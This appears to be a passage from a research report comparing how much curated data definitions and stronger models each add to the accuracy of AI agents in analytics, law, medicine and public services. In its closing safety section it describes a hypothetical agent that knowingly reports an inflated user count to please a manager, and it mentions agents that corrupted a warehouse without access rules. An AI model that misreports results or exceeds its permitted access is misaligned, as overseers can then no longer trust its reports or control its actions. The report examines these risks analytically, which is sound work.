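| Gain from the stronger model | 23.1 points | 22.3 points | |

On these tasks, adding the contract improved accuracy nearly twice as much as switching to the stronger model. GLM with the contract also beat GPT-5.6 without it by 18 points. A company that could make only one of the two improvements should have chosen the contract.

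The contract's definitions added about 41 points to the accuracy of GLM, the weaker model, and 40 to that of GPT-5.6, so the gain hardly depended on which model used them. They removed a larger share of GPT-5.6's errors, 64% compared with 48% for GLM.

The other two models' scores show that this neat result is partly luck. DeepSeek and Sonnet 5 scored almost the same with only the schema, but the contract raised DeepSeek's score by 34.0 points and Sonnet 5's by 45.5. A model's score without a source therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will use one.

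### What better models fix and what they don't

Ye also separated two kinds of difficulty that remained once the agent had the contract. For 176 of the hard tasks, the answer is something that Ye's ready-made tables compute directly, such as the total fees a merchant paid in a period. Because the tables gave the correct answer for all 176, the contract must contain enough information to solve them. Ye calls an agent's shortfall on these tasks the derivation gap, because the agent had the definitions but failed to derive a correct query from them.

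Another 148 hard tasks need the same definitions plus further reasoning. They ask, for example, what would happen if something were different, or which type of merchant would pay the highest fee on a given transaction. Ye calls the shortfall on these tasks the composition gap. In percentage points, the gaps were:

| | Derivation gap | Composition gap |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39.2 | 54.1 |
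| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.1 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.1 | 43.9 |

Between the weakest and the strongest model, the derivation gap shrinks by 87% and the composition gap by only 19%. GPT-5.6 scored 94.9% on the 176 tasks, compared with DeepSeek's 62.7%. Before running GPT-5.6, Ye had published a prediction that it would score well above DeepSeek if capability was what mattered.

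A strong model with a good written definition should answer a question like "How many weekly active users did we have last week?" almost as well as one with a ready-made table. But it may well fail, even with the right definition, if a manager asks how the count would have changed under a different fraud rule. A person should probably check such answers for now.

The trend in the derivation gap is based on few models, and the two strongest are 21 points apart. The composition gap is also harder to interpret, because there is no ready-made table to prove that the contract alone is enough for those tasks.

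When the agent failed despite having the contract, search was rarely the cause. With the contract, GLM got 33 tasks wrong that it had answered correctly with the manual or with only the schema. In 26 of those tasks, it had looked up the relevant definitions but misapplied them.

The study covers one benchmark, and 294 of its 332 hard tasks are about fees. On the other 38, the contract gave no detectable advantage. GPT-5.6 answered 14 of those correctly with only the schema and 11 with the contract. On the easy tasks, all four models did best with the manual. When Ye ran GLM with the contract a second time, 23% of the tasks changed from right to wrong or the reverse, though overall accuracy moved only from 57.9% to 60.3%. Ye's figures show that definitions help greatly with the questions they cover, but they can't be used to predict how much a contract would help in another company.

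### Two tests by firms that sell semantic layers

Cube and dbt Labs both sell semantic layers, so they have an interest in showing that the data matter more than the model. Their tests are still useful because both companies published the methods and the code.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube, gave three models 99 scored questions about a retail company's data. Each model had one attempt to write a query and couldn't run it first. In one condition it saw only the schema, and in the other it also saw a document of about 9,000 characters, written by an analyst who knew the data. The document explained, for example, that the inventory table contains daily snapshots, which should not be added together. Without the document, models often added them and reported stock levels about 1,000 times too high.

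| | Schema only | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

Rumiantsau and Fokeev conclude that the document explains essentially all of the significant differences in accuracy and that the choice of model explains none. The evidence for the document's effect is convincing, but the conclusion about models is much weaker. All three were frontier models of the same generation, set to the same level of reasoning effort, so there was little difference in capability to measure. The test also had only 99 questions, too few to reliably detect a difference of 5 points.

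Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, tested a wider range of models and got a different result. The system in the test supplied approved definitions and checked every query against them before running it. On a deliberately difficult set of questions about vehicle safety, accuracy was 91% for Claude Sonnet 5, 86% for Claude Opus 4.8, 60% for GPT-5.2 and 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model. So a company can choose among similar models by price, as Rumiantsau and Fokeev suggest, but it can't assume that any model will be accurate enough once the definitions are in place.

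Ganz and Perigaud of dbt Labs compared models from different years by asking 11 questions about an insurance company's data, 20 times each. In November 2023, GPT-4 wrote correct SQL in 32.7% of attempts. In March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both scored 64.5%. According to dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026), both years' runs used the original tables without any remodelling, so the gain of about 32 points came from the models.

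Ganz and Perigaud then added three tables that joined some of the original ones. Among the newer models, Sonnet's score rose another 26 points to 90.0%, and Codex's rose 20 points to 84.1%. These gains were somewhat smaller than those from a little over two years of progress in models. But Ganz and Perigaud had designed the new tables to make these 11 questions answerable, so the tables would probably help less with questions nobody had anticipated.

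Better tables can also reveal differences between models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex performed similarly on the original tables, but on the new ones GPT-5.2 scored 68%, 16 points below Codex.

### Anthropic's rise from 21% to 95%

Anthropic reports the largest gain. Claude answered no more than 21% of the company's test questions correctly without skills, and consistently more than 95% with them. The rise of at least 74 points may not be due entirely to better data, because the skills combine reference documents, which are data in the sense used here, with instructions for using them, about a dozen ready-made methods of analysis and review by other agents.

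Anthropic measured only some of these parts separately. The review raised accuracy by 6%, and access to thousands of past queries changed it by less than a point. The remaining gain could come mostly from the reference documents, from the instructions for using them, or from the two together. Ye's results make the last explanation plausible, since neither definitions nor tools helped much alone.

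The comparison may also understate the data's contribution. If Anthropic's canonical tables were already in place when the agent scored 21%, the 74-point gain doesn't include their effect. After the instructions went out of date, accuracy fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month. That fall is better evidence that the content of the documents matters, because the agent still had its tools and procedure.

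### When more documentation hardly helps

Other tests have found that extra information about the data makes little difference. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, built a benchmark of 104 questions, each of which requires data from at least two databases. They deliberately made the data messy. They wrote the same identifier differently in different tables, for example, and buried dates in paragraphs of text. Agents normally received a description of the databases and some hints about these problems. Removing both lowered accuracy only slightly:

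| | Descriptions and hints | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 47% |

The agents made up for the missing descriptions and hints by exploring the data, where much of the same information was visible. This took three to nine more tool calls per question. About 62% of the questions also require expert knowledge, but at least some of it is public. For instance, a model can learn in training that a share's volatility should be calculated from prices adjusted for splits and dividends, but it can't learn a company's own definition of an active user that way.

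Most of the errors also came after the choice of data. Ma and colleagues had a model classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 57% to faulty execution, 31% to a faulty plan and only 11% to choosing the wrong data. A person who checked 30 of the classifications fully agreed with 20 of them, so the percentages are rough, but the order of the causes was the same. On one dataset, no agent answered any question correctly, because the agents' search patterns didn't recognise all the ways dates were written. A better description of the tables would not have solved that problem.

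*Same Context, Different Agents* reports a similarly small effect with newer models. Seven models worked on 1,514 tasks, with and without a semantic layer that GPT-5.5 had written by examining the data. The layer raised accuracy by 4.6 points for models that tended to give up early and by 3.0 points for models that tended to answer without looking at the data. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which usually investigated thoroughly. The choice of model mattered far more, with average accuracy without the layer ranging from 14.9% for GLM-4.7-Flash to 69.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

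The layer didn't help the strongest models partly because some of them stopped checking. In the runs where they no longer used any tools, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. Among 100 answers that changed from right to wrong, the layer's text had misled the agent in only 2, while the agent had stopped checking in 25. For example, if a layer correctly describes a column as containing each product's price, an agent may use that column without opening the table and noticing another column with discounted prices.

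Definitions written by people may still help strong models despite this result. A model wrote this layer from the same data that the agents could inspect, so a thorough agent could find most of its contents in the data. Ye's contract, by contrast, contained rules that were not visible in the tables, and it helped the strongest model about as much as the weakest.

MotherDuck's *Does "AI-Ready Data" simply mean "Good Data Modeling"?* makes the strongest case against extra documentation. MotherDuck, which sells a data warehouse, gave three frontier models 500 questions from BIRD with only the database schemas, and reports about 95% accuracy. Adding comments explaining the columns raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the 151 questions used to develop the test and by 0.2 points on the other 349.

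The 95% depends on generous scoring. Under BIRD's strict rules, the models scored 64% on the first group of questions and 58% on the second. Some of the difference is justified, since MotherDuck found errors in 49 of the first 151 official answers. But much of it comes from using a model to judge whether a person would accept each answer. That model passed many answers with missing or extra rows if the interpretation was defensible. This standard is too lenient for a company that has its own definition of a metric, because counting 1,312,000 active users from the events table is also a defensible interpretation.

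The databases were also easy to understand, with seven tables on average and mostly clear names. Comments raised accuracy by 8.7 points for the hardest database and lowered it by 2.9 points for the easiest. In MotherDuck's *Text-to-SQL, Data Modeling for LLMs, MCP, and Dives with Jacob Matson* (2026), Matson, who ran the test, describes accuracy as a data modelling problem, not a language model problem. Clear table names are also a form of curation, so the test mainly shows that a company can put some of its definitions in the tables rather than a separate document.

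MotherDuck's later tests on DABStep, the benchmark Ye used, support this reading. The benchmark's tables are clear but don't contain the fee rules. *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* reports 88% accuracy when the agent searched for relevant passages by similarity, 93% when the rules were put in the prompt and in new tables and views, and 100% when the agent could browse a curated layer by topic. The 100% doesn't predict accuracy on new questions, because the author kept revising the layer until the agent made no more mistakes on these ones. The author also expects the layer to work less well with any model other than the one it was tuned for.

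MotherDuck's *Trust the agents you build on your data* (2026) describes a test with 40 questions about an artificial company with 82 tables of data. A 450-line guide to the company's business terms raised accuracy from 50% to 73%.

### Why there is no fixed share

The gains from adding information about the data range from almost nothing to more than 40 points:

| Test | Information added | Gain in points |
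|---|---|---|
| Ye | Fee rules that the tables don't show | 34 to 46 |
| MotherDuck, 82 tables | A guide to business terms | 23 |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | Definitions and quirks of retail data | 17 to 23 |
| Ma and colleagues | Descriptions, and hints about messy data | 2 to 5 |
| *Same Context, Different Agents* | A model's description of the data | −0.4 to 4.6 |
| MotherDuck, BIRD | Comments on mostly clear columns | 0.2 to 1.1 |

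These tests used different models and scoring rules, so small differences between their results mean little. The overall pattern still fits the formula for the gain. Information helps most when the agent couldn't have found or guessed it, and hardly at all when the agent could have worked it out from the tables.

The agent must also be able to use the information, so very weak models may gain little from it. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite BIRD's original tests, in which adding a sentence of knowledge to each question raised accuracy by 20 points for GPT-4 but only 5 for T5-Base, a much weaker model. So a stronger model can gain more than a weak one from private rules, but less from a description of data it would have inspected anyway.

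Even within one test, the share can depend on which improvement comes first. Ganz and Perigaud's results before they added the new tables show this clearly:

| | Model writes SQL | Semantic layer | Gain from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 32.7% | 60.5% | 27.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex, 2026 | 64.5% | 72.7% | 8.2 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 31.8 points | 12.2 points | |

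Changing both the model and the method raised accuracy by 40 points. If the company adds the layer first and upgrades the model later, the layer adds 27.8 of those points, or about 70%. If it upgrades the model first, the layer adds 8.2 points, or about 20%. Neither figure is the true share, because when the effects of the model and the data multiply, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

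In this case, the layer could answer only 8 of the 11 questions, so no model using it could score above 72.7%. On those 8 questions, the layer added 56 points for GPT-4, 38 for Sonnet and 49 for Codex. The choice of questions therefore changes the result as much as the order does.

### Fewer confident errors without higher accuracy

Accuracy figures miss most of the semantic layer's benefit because they count an error message and a believable wrong number as the same failure, although only the wrong number is a confident error. In the table above, the 2026 models were only about 8 points more accurate with the layer than without it. But with the layer they gave no wrong numbers, because it returned an error message for every question it couldn't answer and the models got all the others right. When the models wrote their own SQL, up to 35.5% of their answers were wrong numbers.

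Pillai's difficult questions show the same thing across four models. The table compares Pillai's system with the average of two simpler ones, which gave the model only information about the tables. Subtracting the share of right answers from the share of queries that ran gives the share that ran and returned a wrong result:

| | Right, simpler systems | Right, Pillai's system | Ran but wrong, simpler systems | Ran but wrong, Pillai's system |
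|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 86% | 45% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 91% | 24% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 60% | 26% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 25% | 63% | 38% |

With the approved definitions and checks in Pillai's system, GPT-5.2 was no more accurate, but it returned less than a third as many wrong results. Llama became less accurate but also returned far fewer wrong results. Measuring only accuracy would miss these reductions. The figures are rough, because at most 24 of the 40 questions had an answer and Pillai ran the simpler systems only once.

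Llama's results also show that preventing one kind of error doesn't make an agent reliable. With the simpler systems, Llama used invented metrics on 70% of the questions, compared with 4% with Pillai's. But more than a third of its answers to the answerable questions were still wrong results from queries that had passed every check.

The reverse can happen with a better model, if it answers more questions correctly but also attempts more of those it should decline.

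A company can measure how much the model and the source each contribute to accuracy on its own questions by testing a cheaper model and a better one, each with and without the source, and sorting the replies into right, wrong and declined. The questions should include some that the source doesn't cover. If the cheaper model with the source makes fewer confident errors than the better model without it, the company should probably pay for the source before paying for the better model.

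## Evidence from law, medicine and public services

Lawyers and doctors had curated sources long before language models existed. Professional editors have maintained the case-law databases of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters for decades, and doctors look up treatments in reference works such as UpToDate. AI tools that search these libraries show how many errors remain when the sources are already curated.

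### A real citation and a supporting one

Courts have reprimanded lawyers for filing documents that cited cases an AI had invented. A tool that searches a library of real cases can mostly avoid citing invented ones, but it can still cite a real case for a claim the case doesn't support.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) scores an answer's citations separately from its correctness. One of its examples is the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that says this is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

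Software can easily check that *Miranda* exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the statement it is cited for. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its AI tool. Magesh and colleagues point out that this claim was true only in that the links led to real documents. A tool that cited the same school segregation case for every question would also meet that standard.

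### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools between March and May 2024. They registered 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't later pick only the ones the tools got wrong. The questions covered general legal research (80), law that varied by place or had changed (70), facts about particular cases (30) and false premises (22).

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or a citation that didn't support its claim. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing sources. The last column leaves out the incomplete answers:

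| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no documents to consult. Ask Practical Law AI did as well as Lexis+ AI on this measure only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers instead of cases and statutes, so it often lacked the article it needed. Westlaw's rate was higher partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer is more likely to contain a false statement.

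The researchers chose difficult questions, so these rates don't show how often lawyers encountered errors in everyday use. The rates also apply to early products. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test.

The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, which allowed the researchers to look for the causes of the hallucinated answers. The columns don't add up to 100% because an answer could have several causes, or none that was clear:

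| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was search. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept with a similar name. Westlaw more often found useful text but misread it. In one answer, it stated that the Supreme Court had established a rule in *Robers v. United States*, when the Court had held the opposite.

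Sources that don't apply are a particular problem in law because a legal library has to keep overruled decisions. Lexis+ AI described one such decision as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Both cases belong in the library, so the tool also had to work out which one prevailed.

Westlaw's editors put a red flag on decisions that are no longer good law, but its AI tool seems to have used these flags badly. It repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answers first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any flagged case. If so, the flags led it to drop the citation but keep the false statement, which made the error harder to check.

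### Newer legal tools compared with ChatGPT

By 2025, a general chatbot with web search could match some specialist legal tools on accuracy, but its citations were weaker. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares ChatGPT with three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on about 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from.

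ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, the same as the average for the three legal tools, which ranged from 78% to 81%. On citations, the legal tools averaged 6 points higher than ChatGPT. Graders gave full marks only if the sources were valid and relevant and included those in the model answer, so an obscure lower-court case earned less than the controlling decision. These scores include partial credit, so the 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong, and the citation score doesn't measure how often a real source failed to support a claim.

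The legal tools often search only their own databases, which improves their citations but can make them miss recent changes. One question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. Of the three states, every legal tool missed at least Colorado, which had just repealed its law. ChatGPT correctly identified the two states whose laws were still in force, but cited an article about the subject instead of the laws.

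Some errors came from misunderstanding the question. A question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" concerned securities, but some AI products took it to be about real estate. The lawyers who answered the same questions for comparison got full marks on this one, while the AI products scored between 3% and 80%. Across all the questions, the lawyers scored lower, at 69% compared with 74% to 78% for the AI products, but they received fewer zeros.

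These results give little indication of whether the products Magesh and colleagues tested have improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, which the rules allowed. The published scores may therefore be better than those of a typical legal tool.

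### Do doctors get better answers from specialist tools?

Two medical comparisons from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Both included OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature.

The first began as a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. It compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. A version in *Nature Medicine* used newer models, and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives its results on 500 exam-style questions (MedQA) and 500 health conversations scored against doctors' criteria (HealthBench):

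| | MedQA accuracy | HealthBench score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Claude answered only three more MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence did. The general models also did better on 100 real questions from doctors. Twelve clinicians graded those answers without knowing which system wrote them.

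Both makers objected. OpenEvidence called for a retraction. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, it argued that general models had already seen the public test questions and answers. It also said that HealthBench penalised answers for style, citing one that scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, said that the models that score HealthBench answers "tend to reward family resemblance" (quoted in Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip*, 2026). In a statement, UpToDate also criticised the small sample of real questions and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for grading.

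The peer reviewers had raised similar concerns about the two public tests, so the researchers added the real questions. OpenEvidence also alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system for a medical AI of their own. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said they stood by the study and had made the required disclosures.

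In the second comparison, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. Each doctor judged questions in their own specialty and didn't know which system had written which answer. The general models could search the web. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each system won minus the percentage it lost, with ties counting as neither:

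| | Accuracy | Source quality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −22.1 |

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. But the researchers were independent of the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors the company emailed completed the survey. Doctors who had no OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 22.6 points.

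The table shows doctors' preferences, so it doesn't give an error rate. The doctors saw no citations and took a median of about two minutes per comparison, so they had little chance to check whether the sources supported the answers. Length also influenced them, since every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

The grading method probably explains part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues also had doctors compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points, but it had come well behind the general models when HealthBench questions were scored automatically. When they asked AI models to judge the same pairs as the doctors, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which gives some support to Bonis's complaint. The source of the real questions may also matter. Feng and colleagues say that the questions in the *Nature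 Medicine* study came from a hospital's ChatGPT system, so each kind of tool did best on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it.

Neither study shows how much a medical library contributes. OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't disclose which models they use, so the differences could come from the model, the sources or the way the tool presents its answers. To separate these, researchers would have to give one model different libraries, as Ye did with data contracts.

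### Where medical answers go wrong

Recalling a guideline is now the easy part. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten AI systems 319 questions about what guidelines recommend, in Chinese, and every system answered at least 311 correctly. The systems did much worse on 365 real laboratory reports that came with little background and no statement of the patient's problem. The average share of available points at each step was:

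| Step | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identify the relevant clinical information | 77% |
| Do the necessary calculations | 39% |
| State the rule that applies and name a source for it | 17% |
| Apply the evidence to the patient | 37% |
| Recommend what to do | 16% |

Every system scored higher for applying evidence than for stating the rule and its source. The systems probably used some rules without citing them, so the 17% may reflect missing citations as well as missing knowledge. The scores also depend on how much a system writes, because longer answers met more of the criteria in the two models the researchers checked.

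OpenEvidence had the best overall score on the laboratory reports, 44.7%, but came seventh of the ten systems on 852 simpler cases that stated the clinical question. Its result on the reports fits the idea that a specialist tool helps most when the user hasn't identified which evidence is needed. But the researchers used OpenEvidence through its website and the others under different conditions, so the comparison isn't exact.

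A medical tool can also misreport a real source that it cites. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from a Wisconsin health librarians' association, describes a study in which Paije Wilson and colleagues asked OpenEvidence about drug treatments. They found inaccuracies in both its answers and its summaries of the sources it cited.

Some clinical questions have no answer in the published literature. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) reports that OpenEvidence gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of doctors' questions, compared with 2% to 10% for general models of the time. ChatRWD, an agent that runs a new comparative study on request, did so for 58%. Its advantage was clearest on questions that no published study had addressed.

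### Official guidance on GOV.UK

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, answers only from guidance published on the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. GDS credits its data scientists and better underlying models. The assistant drew on official guidance throughout, so most of the improvement presumably came from how it found and used the text.

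GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of the published guidance, and many of the answers it counted as inaccurate answered part of the question correctly. This is stricter than the test by Magesh and colleagues, who counted a partly complete answer as correct if everything in it was true. So the 10% error rate for GOV.UK Chat isn't directly comparable with the legal tools' 17% to 33%.

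GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of questions within its scope, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the questions it answers, about 79 in every 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

An incomplete answer can mislead even if every sentence in it comes from official guidance. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a case in which GOV.UK Chat left out a threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to tell whether the threshold applied to the user. The guidance was sound, so the error came from how GOV.UK Chat used it. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists completeness as a separate criterion from following the retrieved content, so a reply like this one could follow the guidance and still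 fail for being incomplete.

### Why company data can give different results

General models were trained on much of public law and medicine, so a library improves their answers less. The three general models in the *Nature Medicine* study scored at least 90% on exam questions. In the test by Vals AI, ChatGPT sometimes said it couldn't find a law and then answered from memory, which could still earn it some points. An agent can't answer from memory when it needs a company's private definition of an active user. A curated source should therefore improve accuracy more in a company than these comparisons suggest.

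A model's memory can also conflict with a legal source. Magesh and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI with a question about when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. The tool described the standard as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022 and all three articles the tool cited discussed the change. The model may have relied on its memory of decades of older text instead of the articles, or it may have misread the articles. A company's agent should face this conflict less often.

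A company also has more control over its source. It can delete an old definition of revenue or compile the new one into code, whereas a legal publisher has to keep overruled cases and can't settle a question on which courts disagree. The right entry should therefore be easier to find and rank in a company than in a law library. But an agent could still leave out an exception, as GOV.UK Chat did, if the definition is a prose document that the agent has to interpret.

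## What this means for safety as models become more capable

More capable models make fewer errors, but people may be less likely to notice those that remain. How much a curated source helps depends on what causes the errors.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

Suppose three agents at the invented company all report 1,312,000 weekly active users when the official count is 840,000, each for a different reason. The first never saw the definition. The second read it but misapplied it, counting visitors instead of accounts. The third worked out the right number but knowingly reported the higher one because the manager had mentioned that the board was hoping for growth.

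A curated definition corrects the first agent. It can help the second if the company builds it into a ready-made table. It doesn't change the behaviour of the third, which already had the right number, but anyone who checks that agent's reply can compare it with the definition.

Experiments that show the value of definitions provide little evidence about misreporting. Skills raised the accuracy of Anthropic's agent from at most 21% to above 95%, so missing definitions and instructions had evidently caused most of the earlier errors. But the test questions presumably gave the agent no reason to prefer a false answer, and an agent that misreports only when it has something to gain could score just as well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent may still pursue goals that conflict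 with the user's.

Ye's test of access rules has the same limit. Agents without the rules corrupted the warehouse twice, while agents with them never tried to change any data, so the enforcement software never had to block anything. Stating the rules may be enough for an agent that would otherwise break them by mistake, but the test doesn't show whether the software would stop an agent that tried to get around them.

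### Will models outgrow curated sources?

Scaffolding is the instructions, tools and checks that a company builds around a model. One position is that models will stop needing it as they improve. The premises are that most errors come from weaknesses in the model, that the next model will remove many of those weaknesses, and that waiting is easier than working around them. Anthropic's data team partly agrees, since it removes instructions that newer models no longer need. The team says waiting takes much less work but may not suit a company that can't tolerate errors in the meantime.

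The other position is that the bottleneck is missing context. On this view, training can't supply a company's definitions because they are private, local or new, and a model can't deduce a choice somebody else made. Anthropic's team largely agrees too, and describes accuracy in analytics as a problem of context and verification, not of generating code. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different parts of the scaffolding.

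An agent doesn't have to learn a fact in training if it can find that fact in the data while working, as the strongest models often did in *Same Context, Different Agents*. But if nobody has recorded a decision, even an excellent model can only notice that the record is missing and ask.

Ye's results partly support each position. The contract helped the strongest model about as much as the weakest, so better models still needed the definitions. But the strongest model rarely failed to turn a definition into a correct query, so Ye advises building a ready-made table only for a metric that the agent demonstrably fails to work out. Questions that required further reasoning remained hard even when the strongest model had the contract.

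Even with every definition removed, Ye's lookup tools helped the two stronger models more than the two weaker ones, which contradicts the simplest version of the first position. Stronger models can therefore gain more from some scaffolding, although the experiment covered only four models.

### How the two remedies scale

A better model helps all its users, including those who have written no definitions. Curation helps only in the areas it covers, and each company has to pay for its own private definitions and keep them current.

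Suppose a company's agent answers 10,000 queries a day with 95% accuracy. It gives 500 wrong answers a day, and these errors are spread evenly across 20 business areas, with 25 in each. If curation removes 40% of the errors in an area, curating one area prevents 10 wrong answers a day. A new model that removes only 10% of errors, but in every area, prevents 50 a day as soon as the company adopts it. Curating five areas would prevent the same number, and curating all 20 would prevent 200.

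Queries are rarely spread so evenly. If one area received half of them, curating that area alone would prevent 100 wrong answers a day. The company should therefore start with the definitions people use most, and also those where an error would do the most harm.

### Accuracy and consistency

Two agents with 95% accuracy can fail in very different ways. One gets the same 5% of questions wrong every time, so the company can find these questions by testing and often fix the errors by adding an entry. The other has a 5% chance of getting any question wrong on any attempt. A manager who asks it the same question on 20 working days has a 64% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer, even though the agent would probably have answered that question correctly in a single test.

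Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that always succeeds or always fails gets a perfect score of 1. This measure is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

From the early 2024 models to the mid-2026 ones, overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on simulated customer-service tasks and barely at all on general assistant tasks. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they could solve a task in more ways. Calibration improved noticeably, but on the general tasks the models' confidence didn't distinguish successes from failures any better than before.

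The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because the researchers excluded 24 others that contained errors such as wrong official answers. Calibration looked better without the faulty tasks, since a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family.

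These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception also caused 73% of the wrong answers, and visual perception matters little to an agent that reads tables. The test is better evidence that a high score on single attempts can hide inconsistency.

A compiled semantic layer removes only part of this inconsistency, since the agent can still ask it for a different metric on different days.

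Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's for both to reach 76% reliability.

### Do people check less as accuracy rises?

People seem to check less when an AI system is usually right. In an experiment from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a job that required mathematical ability. Each candidate's mathematical ability had been measured, so the recruiters' accuracy could be scored. Some recruiters got recommendations from an AI system of randomly assigned quality, and they knew which type they had. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés and were less accurate than those with the worse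 AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

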